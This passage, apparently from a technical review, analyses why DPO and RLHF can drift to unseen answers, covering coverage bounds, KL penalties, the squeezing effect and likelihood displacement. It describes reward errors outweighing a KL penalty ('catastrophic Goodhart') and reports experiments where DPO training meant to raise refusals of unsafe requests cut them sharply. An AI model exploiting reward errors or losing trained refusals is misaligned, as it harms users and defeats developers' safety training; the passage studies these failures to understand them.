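The preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure this by adding up the judges' log-odds around a cycle of three answers. If 80% of judges prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model requires that 94% prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and a larger network doesn't help. Reference margins always add up to zero around such a cycle, so the choice of reference can't cause or fix this misfit. The misfit limits a Bradley-Terry reward model in the same way.

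The remaining condition is that training reaches the optimum over all possible policies. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima once anything restricts the policy, including weight decay, limited model capacity or a fixed number of steps. This is a problem for the usual defence of DPO. On data with one label per pair, the unrestricted optimum ignores the reference, so developers depend on early stopping to keep the policy near the reference. But early stopping is one of the restrictions under which the equivalence with RLHF may fail. Neither the theorem nor the derivation of DPO can establish how large the difference is in a realistic run.

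## Proofs about text outside the data, and what a KL penalty adds

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so probability can shift from both answers to text that nobody compared without changing the loss. Several proofs show how far this shift can go and when a KL penalty prevents it.

### One pair and one unseen answer

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. Judges compare two of them, the chosen and the rejected answer, and prefer the chosen one 73.1% of the time. Nobody compares the third, unseen answer. The reference distribution assigns a probability of 45% to each of the compared answers and 10% to the unseen one, and β = 1.

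A preference of 73.1% has log-odds of 1 and the reference margin is zero, so the best policy margin is 1 nat. The chosen answer must be 2.72 times as probable as the rejected one. Every policy with that ratio minimises the loss, including these two:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Expected DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
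| Close policy | 65.8% | 24.2% | 10.0% | 0.582 | 0.10 |
| Drifted policy | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99.0% | 0.582 | 2.23 |

The drifted policy almost never generates either of the answers that judges compared. Its KL divergence from the reference comes almost entirely from the unseen answer, which it generates 9.9 times as often as the reference does. The DPO loss contains no term for that answer.

The same freedom remains when there are more possible answers. With $N$ answers, a policy has $N-1$ free probabilities, and one preference pair fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of its two answers. If a prompt has two pairs with no answer in common, the ratio between the pairs' total probabilities is also free.

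Training can be more likely to reach one policy than the other even though their losses are equal. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable logit (an unnormalised log-probability). Starting from the reference, gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the chosen answer's logit by 0.5, lowers the rejected answer's by 0.5 and doesn't change the unseen answer's. The answers' probabilities end at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, near the close policy. Training can reach the drifted policy only if something ties the unseen answer's logit to the pair, as shared parameters do in a neural network.

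### Any distribution outside the data minimises the loss

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove the ratio condition in general in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and unlimited labelled pairs, with both answers sampled from some fixed distribution. When the model's label probabilities match the true ones, the policy gives the two answers the same probability ratio as the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ does.

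If the condition holds for every pair that the sampling distribution can produce, the policy is proportional to $\pi^*$ on the covered answers. Xiong and colleagues point out that the probabilities the policy assigns to all other answers do not affect the loss, so they can be arbitrary. DPO is guaranteed to converge to $\pi^*$ only if the data distribution can produce every answer that $\pi^*$ can.

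Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how to turn any policy that minimises the DPO loss into others that also minimise it. Each new policy multiplies the probabilities of all covered answers by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability over the other answers in any way. For example, dividing the close policy's two covered probabilities by 90 gives the drifted policy.

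A language model gives every string some probability, so sampling from it without limit would eventually produce every string. A real dataset often has only two answers per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible strings.

### How a penalty on sampled answers works

Training has to evaluate an unseen answer to penalise the probability placed on it. In RLHF, the policy generates new answers at every update, and training subtracts β times each answer's log-ratio from its reward. The update then raises the probability of answers whose penalised reward is above average and lowers the probability of the others.

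The drifted policy would write the unseen answer in 99 of 100 samples, each with a log-ratio of 2.29. The rare samples of the chosen and rejected answers have log-ratios of −4.1 and −5.1. So if rewards are equal, the update lowers the probability of the unseen answer and raises the probabilities of the other two.

The KL penalty acts more strongly before a policy has collapsed. Its gradient on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which the answer's log-ratio exceeds the KL divergence. For the unseen answer, the gradient is 0.52 when the policy gives it 50% probability but only 0.07 at 99%, because the policy then rarely samples an alternative.

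*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the optimum $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ as a posterior distribution, with the reference as the prior over answers and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Answers with no evidence for or against them should then keep their prior odds relative to each other. The DPO loss applies the prior only to the ratio within each pair, so it doesn't constrain an unlabelled answer to its prior probability.

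Each policy in the table is the posterior for some reward function. With rewards of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one, the close policy is optimal if the unseen answer has a reward of 0.62, and the drifted policy is optimal if it has a reward of 7.4. RLHF would also produce the drifted policy if its reward model gave the unseen answer 7.4.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in hybrid preference optimization. The method keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds the KL divergence, weighted by a coefficient λ and estimated from two answers that the current policy generates for each prompt. These answers need no labels or reward model. In the three-answer example, even a tiny λ breaks the tie between policies with equal DPO loss in favour of the one with the smallest divergence, which gives the unseen answer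 a probability of 11%.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues analyse both kinds of training through coverage, meaning how well the reference gives probability to the answers that a trained policy might produce. They assume that developers sample the preference pairs from the reference. Global coverage requires, for every possible policy,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

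A policy may put all its probability on one answer, so the smallest valid $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is one divided by the probability the reference gives its least likely answer, which is 10 in the three-answer example. Local coverage requires the same bound, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. A policy within 0.10 nats of the example's reference can give the unseen answer at most 26%, so the local constant is 2.6. It rises to 6.9 at 1 nat and equals the global constant from 2.3 nats onward.

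#### Why offline training needs global coverage

For their negative result, Song and colleagues assume that DPO is more accurate than a real run could guarantee. They assume its implicit rewards have a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ relative to the true rewards over the reference's answers. There are again three answers, but the reference now gives one of them zero probability.

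The proof lowers the implicit rewards of both covered answers by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$, which uses all of the permitted error and multiplies the answers' optimal probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}/\beta}$. The remaining probability goes to the uncovered answer. If the mean squared error is 0.01, this answer gets 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. It has zero probability under the reference, so the KL divergence is infinite and the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity. A similar construction works for IPO, even when the policy exactly minimises IPO's expected loss.

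The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the permitted error, but not that gradient descent finds it. The infinity also depends on a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not assign.

Another construction in the same paper avoids the zero. Suppose the reference writes a certain answer once in 10,000 times, and the implicit reward of that answer is 10 too high while all others are exact. The mean squared error is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the error multiplies the answer's relative probability by $e^{100}$, so if the true rewards are equal, the policy almost always writes that answer. Song and colleagues use the construction to show that the forward divergence, which averages over the reference's answers, can be arbitrarily large even when the mean squared error is small.

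#### Why KL-penalised training needs only local coverage

If global coverage holds, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dpo}}}$, measured by the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. Song and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for RLHF with a separate reward model, with $C_\varepsilon$ in place of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

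The proofs have the same two steps. First, a policy that is optimal for its learned reward can fall short of the true optimum only through errors in reward differences, averaged over answers from both policies. Second, because the accuracy assumption concerns answers from the reference, the proofs switch from the reference distribution to those of the two policies, which increases the error by at most a factor equal to the coverage constant.

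RLHF can use the local constant because its KL divergence is bounded. If every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence at the optimum is at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 nats for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. This bound holds because the divergence equals the policy's average of $r/\beta$ minus $\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is at least the reference's average of $r/\beta$.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this limit on the reward, their counterexample would also defeat RLHF, because the learned reward for the uncovered answer could grow indefinitely. They defend the assumption by pointing out that RLHF developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit on text outside the data, so the difference between the two methods comes partly from sampling and partly from clipping.

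#### How large the constants are for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most $10^{-94}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{94}$ for any reference. A bound with that factor is uninformative at any achievable accuracy. The reference with the smallest $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ gives all strings equal probability, so it offers no protection against gibberish. Global coverage and adequacy are therefore different properties of a reference.

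The local constant is hardly smaller than the global one when the reference gives every string some probability. Suppose a policy copies such a reference but writes its least likely string, of probability $10^{-94}$, 9% of the time. Its KL divergence is below 20 nats, because 9% of $\ln 10^{94}$ is about 19.5. The string is $9\times10^{92}$ times as probable as under the reference, so the local constant at 20 nats is at most about eleven times smaller than the global one. Song and colleagues warn that a limited divergence still permits exponentially large ratios, so they assume a reasonably small $C_\varepsilon$, but it can't be small over all strings of even moderate length. The sharp separation in their theorems needs references that give some answers zero probability.

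The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a more useful guarantee. With rewards between $-R'$ and $R'$, no answer or group of answers can become more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference. For $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 500 million. If the reference produces gibberish once in a trillion answers, the optimum produces it at most about once in 2,000, but the bound is useless if the reference produces it once in a thousand. The argument doesn't assume coverage, but it requires a reference that makes gibberish extremely rare, a bounded reward, and training that reaches the optimum.

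### Bad references and extreme rewards

A sampled KL penalty measures a policy's distance from whatever reference the developer supplies. Suppose the reference in the three-answer example gives the chosen and rejected answers 5% each and the unseen answer 90%. The reference margin is still zero, so the DPO loss does not change for any policy. But the close policy's KL divergence rises to 1.86 nats and the drifted policy's falls to 0.07, so the penalty now favours the drifted policy. Sampling more answers would only make the estimates of these divergences more precise.

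*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, although its aim is to combine the strengths of several models. Its objective penalises a weighted average of the KL divergences from several references. The paper proves that this is equivalent to using one reference, their normalised geometric mean. With equal weights, the good and bad references from the three-answer example combine into one that gives the answers 25%, 25% and 50%. A string that one reference makes extremely improbable stays improbable in the combination, even if it is a good answer that no other reference disfavours.

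Very large errors in the reward are a separate problem. Suppose a policy copies the reference except that it writes one specific answer in a small fraction δ of cases. If the reference gives this answer probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly $\delta\ln(1/q)$, and the average reward rises by δ times the answer's reward advantage. The penalty exceeds the gain only if this advantage is below about $\beta\ln(1/q)$. For a string with $q=e^{-1500}$, which is plausible for a hundred random tokens, the threshold at β = 0.1 is 150.

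If errors can exceed this threshold without limit, the penalty fails even at a tiny KL divergence. For example, the reward model might wrongly give a reward of 100 million to an answer with $q=e^{-10000}$. A policy that writes this answer once in a million times has a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats, and its average reward is 100 higher even though its other answers are exactly as good as the reference's. The penalty fails in this way when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that under the reference the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than exponentially. AI safety researchers call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

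Clipping the reward rules out this case, and most reward models produce rewards far below 100 million anyway. Moderate errors are still possible, though. In the three-answer example, a reward of 7.4 for the unseen answer is enough to outweigh the penalty at β = 1.

### Later versions of the coverage conditions

The 2025 analysis of multiple references also introduces a local condition based on the forward KL divergence, for training that penalises this divergence instead. The condition is convenient because one can estimate the divergence from the reference's answers. But a policy that moves 10% of its probability from those answers to a single string has a forward divergence of at most 0.105 nats, however improbable the string is. The forward constant at that radius is therefore at least a tenth of the global one, so the condition is almost as demanding as global coverage.

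Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, extend the local condition to a method that tries small random changes to the model's weights to find directions that raise the probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones. The theoretical version calculates each candidate policy's exact KL divergence and discards any candidate that exceeds a limit. Every policy it keeps falls short of the best one within the limit by at most the local constant times the root-mean-square reward error. Chen and colleagues state that the KL limit doesn't imply coverage, which must be assumed separately.

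Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm estimates the KL divergence, because computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. The algorithm samples answers from the current policy, divides each log-ratio by the answer's length, and takes smaller steps when the average exceeds a threshold. The smaller steps go in the same direction, so the policy can still drift, only more slowly. Chen and colleagues say their theorem does not apply to this version.

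Another group of methods lowers the estimated reward where there is little evidence. Song and colleagues note that with such explicit pessimism, the data need to cover only the optimal policy, though the known algorithm for this is impractical for language models. They conjecture that a KL penalty alone cannot give the same guarantee. Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for rewards that are linear in some features of the answer. Their method subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the answer's features get further from those the data cover. An answer unlike any in the pairs would lose reward, even if the reference made it likely.

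*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to DPO itself. It constructs a range of plausible reward differences for each pair of answers and trains against the worst case in that range. The bound on the policy's shortfall assumes a correct preference model and a reference that gives every answer some probability. Its "coverage" guarantee concerns how often the range contains the true value. That guarantee requires new comparisons to resemble the labelled ones, so it does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of text.

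### When answers share parameters

Several assumptions behind these theorems fail for real models. Training stops before the optimum, the pairs often come from models other than the reference, and no one can guarantee that the rewards are as accurate as the theorems assume. The non-uniqueness results also assume that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update on one pair changes the probabilities of other text.

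According to a theorem by Kim and colleagues, one step of gradient descent does not change the probability of an answer absent from the data. In their test with a single preference pair, the probability of an unrelated answer hardly changed, as predicted, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable.

Shared parameters can let two answers determine the reward of a third. Song and colleagues describe three answers by two features each, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and assume that the reward is linear in the features. The data compare only (1, 0) and (½, ½), but the difference between their features equals the difference between (½, ½) and (0, 1). A policy that learns the first reward difference therefore also learns the second. The data need only cover the features here, which is a far weaker requirement than covering all strings.

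The example's printed reward weights are 10 and 1, which would make (1, 0) the best answer and contradict the paper's conclusion. With the weights swapped, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. A uniform reference gives each answer a probability of 33%, and the optimum at β = 1 gives them 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. Both compared answers, including the better one, become much less probable, but the developer wants this shift here because the unseen answer is the best.

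The same mechanism can produce the drifted policy. Suppose again that the reference gives the chosen and rejected answers 45% each and the unseen answer 10%. The chosen answer is 10 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the unseen answer is 74 tokens longer than the rejected one. If the policy's only trainable parameter is a bonus per token of length, the labels determine a unique bonus of 0.1 nats per token, which gives the unseen answer 99%. If length had nothing to do with the judges' preference, this is surface-form learning, and it has caused off-distribution degeneration.

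A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. A reward model that also depends only on length would learn the same bonus of 0.1 per token and give the unseen answer a reward of 7.4. RLHF at β = 1 would then arrive at the same policy as DPO, because the higher reward would outweigh the penalty for a divergence of 2.23 nats. Clipping the reward at 1 would reduce the unseen answer's probability to 14%, although the reward model would still score longer answers higher before clipping.

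## Small experiments in which every probability can be watched

The length example assumed a policy with a single trainable parameter. Real networks have many, and it is hard to predict which unseen answers will change in probability when a network is trained on a preference pair. In 2024 several groups ran contrastive training on problems small enough to record the probability of each answer or token throughout. The models are old, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still build on the results.

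### Unseen answers gain in small networks

The simplest example needs no neural network. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind Contrastive Preference Optimization) considers a reference policy that gives two answers 50% each and a third answer zero. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. If the trained policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. Every policy with $b=0$ and $a$ above zero minimises this loss, including one that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90%. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, could not reach that policy, because its KL penalty on the third answer would be infinite. Like the earlier example of the drifted policy, this one only shows what the loss permits.

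Xu and colleagues then trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. The best answer to each prompt was the one with the same number. The preference pairs covered only some of the prompt-answer combinations. DPO raised the probability of some answers that the pairs didn't cover, in one case from 11% under the reference policy to 23%. A reward model trained on the same pairs also gave uncovered answers scores that were too high, but PPO with that reward model still learned the best policy.

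Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty only pulls an answer's probability back towards the reference model's 11%. PPO pushed the probability well below that, so the learned reward must also have favoured the best answer.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tracked the answers' probabilities over a whole training run. Their policy was a three-layer network with four prompts and ten answers. Four answers served as chosen answers, four as rejected ones, and two never appeared in the data. The network initially gave each of the eight answers in the data a probability of 12% and each unseen answer about 2%. They trained it for 500 passes over the data with the ordinary DPO loss, using the starting network as the reference.

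At first the chosen answers gained and the rejected ones lost, as intended. Later the chosen answers declined too, and the probability went to the two unseen answers. Yan and colleagues name three properties after this sequence: a drastic drop in rejected answers, a degradation of training into mere suppression of them, and a dispersion of probability to unseen answers. They explain it by comparing the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

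$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big/\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the chosen answer has a probability of 40% and the rejected answer 0.1%, the derivative for the rejected answer is 400 times as large as the derivative for the chosen one. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit and the chosen answer's derivative approaches zero.

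The comparison is misleading because training acts on logits, not probabilities. In terms of log-probabilities, both answers have the same weight $w$, and Yan and colleagues report in their appendix that gradients for individual tokens are similar in size. Learning on the chosen answer does weaken, at the same rate as learning on the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a thousandfold fall in the rejected answer's probability lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.33 if the chosen answer's probability stays the same.

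The formula also doesn't explain why the chosen answers' probabilities fell. If every answer had its own logit, an update on a pair would always raise the chosen answer's probability, so the decline must come from weights that the answers share. Yan and colleagues note that chosen and rejected texts often have many tokens in common, which is a good reason to expect the same decline in language models. But the toy answers contain no tokens, so the toy run shows only that a shared network is enough to cause it.

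### Pushing down an unlikely token helps the likeliest one

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied where probability goes when training lowers a single token. A language model computes a logit for each token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the sum. Suppose gradient descent lowers the log-probability of token $y$ with step size $s$. The logits then change as follows:

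$$z_i\to z_i+s\,p_i\quad(i\neq y),\qquad z_y\to z_y-s\,(1-p_y)$$

Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability $p_i$, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows the effect of one step with $s=1$ on an invented distribution over four tokens.

| Token | Before | Push down D | Push down A | Raise C and push down D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% | 52.3% |
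| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 26.1% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 21.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains more than eight, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the token being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the distribution. When training pushes down A, which was likely to begin with, all the other tokens gain.

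One set of experiments tested the rule on a classifier with 50 classes and no reference model. When all classes were about equally likely, the probability taken from one class spread evenly over the others. In another test, the model gave classes 5 to 11 higher probabilities than the rest. Lowering the probability of class 11, the most likely class, moved that probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Lowering class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, sharply raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

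The last column of the table shows a limit of this analysis. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the terms $s\,p_i$ from the two updates cancel, so only the logits of C and D change, and the chosen token's probability rises. In DPO, the squeezing effect can therefore arise only after the two answers diverge, where the rejected tokens follow text that the chosen answer doesn't share. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave how the two pressures interact to later work.

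They also ran DPO on language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data or from UltraFeedback. For 500 prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled sentences. Nearly all of these became less probable during DPO. They recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. The sum of these log-probabilities over an answer rose on average from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

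This fits the prediction that probability moves to the top token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift could explain repetitive output, since a sharply peaked model gets stuck in loops more easily. But they measured probabilities along the text of the chosen answer, which doesn't show what the model writes when it generates freely. A variant of the experiment gives somewhat stronger support. They first raised the probability of rejected answers by ordinary fine-tuning. The probability of other answers then fell more slowly during DPO, and degenerate output became less common but didn't disappear.

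*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the account to models that process images and text. It traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small but the gradient remains large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The 2026 paper also treats the "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as the same phenomenon, but they are better kept separate because a chosen answer can lose probability even where the squeezing terms cancel.

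### One prompt, two words

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the chosen answers' probability while the preference loss improves. Earlier researchers had reported this fall and attributed it to limited model capacity, large datasets, long answers or the fine-tuning before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues removed as many of the suspected causes as they could.

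The experiments used the Persona dataset, in which the model is given a statement and outputs one token for agreement or disagreement. Three models were first fine-tuned on the tokens later used as the chosen ones. Each run then applied DPO to a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The reference was the usual frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

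| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
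| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless because Llama-3-8B moved from "Yes" to variants such as "yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign and reserve "catastrophic" for shifts to clearly worse answers, such as the move from "No" to "Yes". The catastrophic shifts came from pairs of words with similar meanings. The displacement also appeared with IPO and in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

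Both tokens follow the same prompt here, so the squeezing terms cancel and something else must explain the result. A language model represents the text so far as a vector $h$ (the hidden embedding) and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ (its unembedding). The logit of $z$ is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$. The logit of a token that appears in no pair can therefore rise more than that of the chosen token if its unembedding has a larger component in that direction.

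Suppose each vector is a single number for how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ towards less negative words. Each unit of movement adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "Never". If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" start at 85%, 10% and 5%, they become 53%, 46% and 1% after one unit. After a second unit, "Yes" has 86% and "No" 13%. The loss improves throughout because the probability of "No" keeps rising relative to that of "Never". In a real model the token vectors also change, which raises the chosen token's logit directly and partly counteracts the shift.

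The pair's label is correct in this example, and the model learns a real difference between the words. But it also generalises along that difference to a word that nobody compared. The length example works the same way, except that the difference there is length instead of negativity.

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the two texts matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar a pair looks to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

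$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_k h^w_k,\;\sum_k h^l_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling or high scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, though in the groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the outcome.

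The score is closely tied to length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings are positive. In the extreme case where all the embeddings are the same unit vector, the score is the chosen answer's length times the number of tokens by which the rejected answer is longer. A pair with a 100-token chosen answer and a 120-token rejected answer would then score 2,000, and swapping the lengths would give −2,400. In Razin and colleagues' sample pairs, high scores often go with longer rejected answers. Whether a chosen answer gains or loses probability can thus depend on a surface feature of the pair, whatever the judge's reason for preferring it.

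### Training to refuse lowered refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a more realistic task. They used DPO to train two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked the refusals. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties.

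On the training prompts, the share of refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Similar drops occurred on held-out prompts. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals. Breaking ties at random made little difference, which suggests that the way the reward model ranked refusals did not cause the drop.

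The reference had written both answers of every pair, so it matched the data as closely as possible. It still didn't protect the refusals.

A sampled KL penalty might not have prevented the rise in compliance either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with about a quarter of the requests before training, so the reference already gave compliance substantial probability. A rise from 25.6% to 66.6% can come with a KL divergence of as little as 0.37 nats, if the initial rate was the same for every prompt and the wording of refusals and compliant answers did not change. At β = 0.1, that subtracts 0.04 from the reward. Preventing the rise would take a reward that scores compliance below refusal. An adequate reference makes gibberish improbable, but it does much less to prevent fluent answers that the model already gives sometimes.

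### Larger models depart from the toy results

In Yan and colleagues' four toy scenarios, an answer that the policy might have written itself started at a probability of 12%, and an answer from elsewhere started at 2%. The unwanted shifts were mild when the chosen and rejected answers both started at 12%. They then repeated the scenarios with real models, training Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems for one pass at β = 0.1. Chosen answers came from the 33B model or from the dataset's own solutions, and rejected answers came from the 33B model or from an older Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the results. The table shows results for the 33B model, which earned full marks on 44.5% of problems before training, averaged over two test sets.

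| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Change in chosen log-probability per token | Change in rejected log-probability per token | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model | the model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| the dataset | the model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| the model | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| the dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

As the toy model predicts, rejected answers lost the least probability when the model had written both answers. This scenario gave the best results, yet it was the only one in which the chosen answers also lost probability. The 13B model showed the same pattern, with chosen answers losing 0.05 per token in this scenario and gaining in the other three. A fall in the chosen answers' probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Razin and colleagues likewise think that displacement is often benign in general instruction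 training, because DPO has worked well there.

The toy run probably exaggerates the decline because it repeats the same few pairs 500 times. Yan and colleagues say they designed it to amplify the effects. They defend the repetition by comparing each toy answer to a token, which may occur many times in one pass through a real model's training data. The comparison is reasonable, but a real token appears in changing contexts.

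The evidence also conflicts on whether to train on answers that the policy writes itself. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the squeezing effect, recommends such data because the rejected answers are then likely ones, and pushing down a likely answer does less damage to the rest of the distribution. Yet the refusal rates collapsed on this kind of data. When Razin and colleagues trained instead on answers that various other models had written and people had labelled, the chosen answers gained probability and the refusal rate did not collapse. The two findings are compatible if improbable rejected answers and similarity between the paired answers are separate causes of harm. Sampling both answers from the policy makes the rejected answer more probable, but it can also make the two answers more similar.

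Lowering the probability of rejected answers may also have benefits that the toy runs can't show. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into a part that raises chosen answers and a part that lowers rejected ones. Early in training, lowering rejected answers worked against the paper's targets outside the training distribution, but later it helped move the model towards them. The paper suggests this may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs.

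### A matched reference can leave the harmful push at full strength

Except for the 50-class test, all the DPO runs above had a reference in the loss, usually the starting model itself. They therefore show failures that a matched reference did not prevent, and we can't infer from them how much worse a missing or weak reference would be.

A matched reference can even increase the pressure on the rejected answer in the situation that Ren and Sutherland warn about. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −90. With a matched reference, the pair still starts with a weight of 0.5, so training pushes down hard on an answer that was already extremely unlikely. With a constant reference and β = 0.1, the weight would be only 0.007, because the policy margin of 50 nats already makes the loss small. But a constant reference isn't safer overall,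 because it gives extra weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is the less likely one.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO, the usual way to prepare a reference, adds to the problem. Ren and Sutherland compared models given zero, one or ten passes of this fine-tuning, and the probabilities of the tracked answers fell faster during DPO after more passes. They attribute this to more sharply peaked predictions and less probable rejected answers at the start of DPO. Ten passes is a lot, so the result is more a reason to limit this fine-tuning than to skip it.

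The toy experiments also leave out fluency, which an adequate reference is supposed to supply. None of their eight or ten numbered answers is more fluent than another, and none of the unseen ones is gibberish. The experiments can show probability leaving the training pairs, but whether it ends up on readable text depends on what a language model has learned about language. Measuring how much the reference helps keep probability on readable text requires training runs on real text in which only the reference changes.

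## Training runs that weaken, remove or replace the reference

The oldest relevant run is the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper, whose two printed summaries degenerate into repetitions of "when". Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

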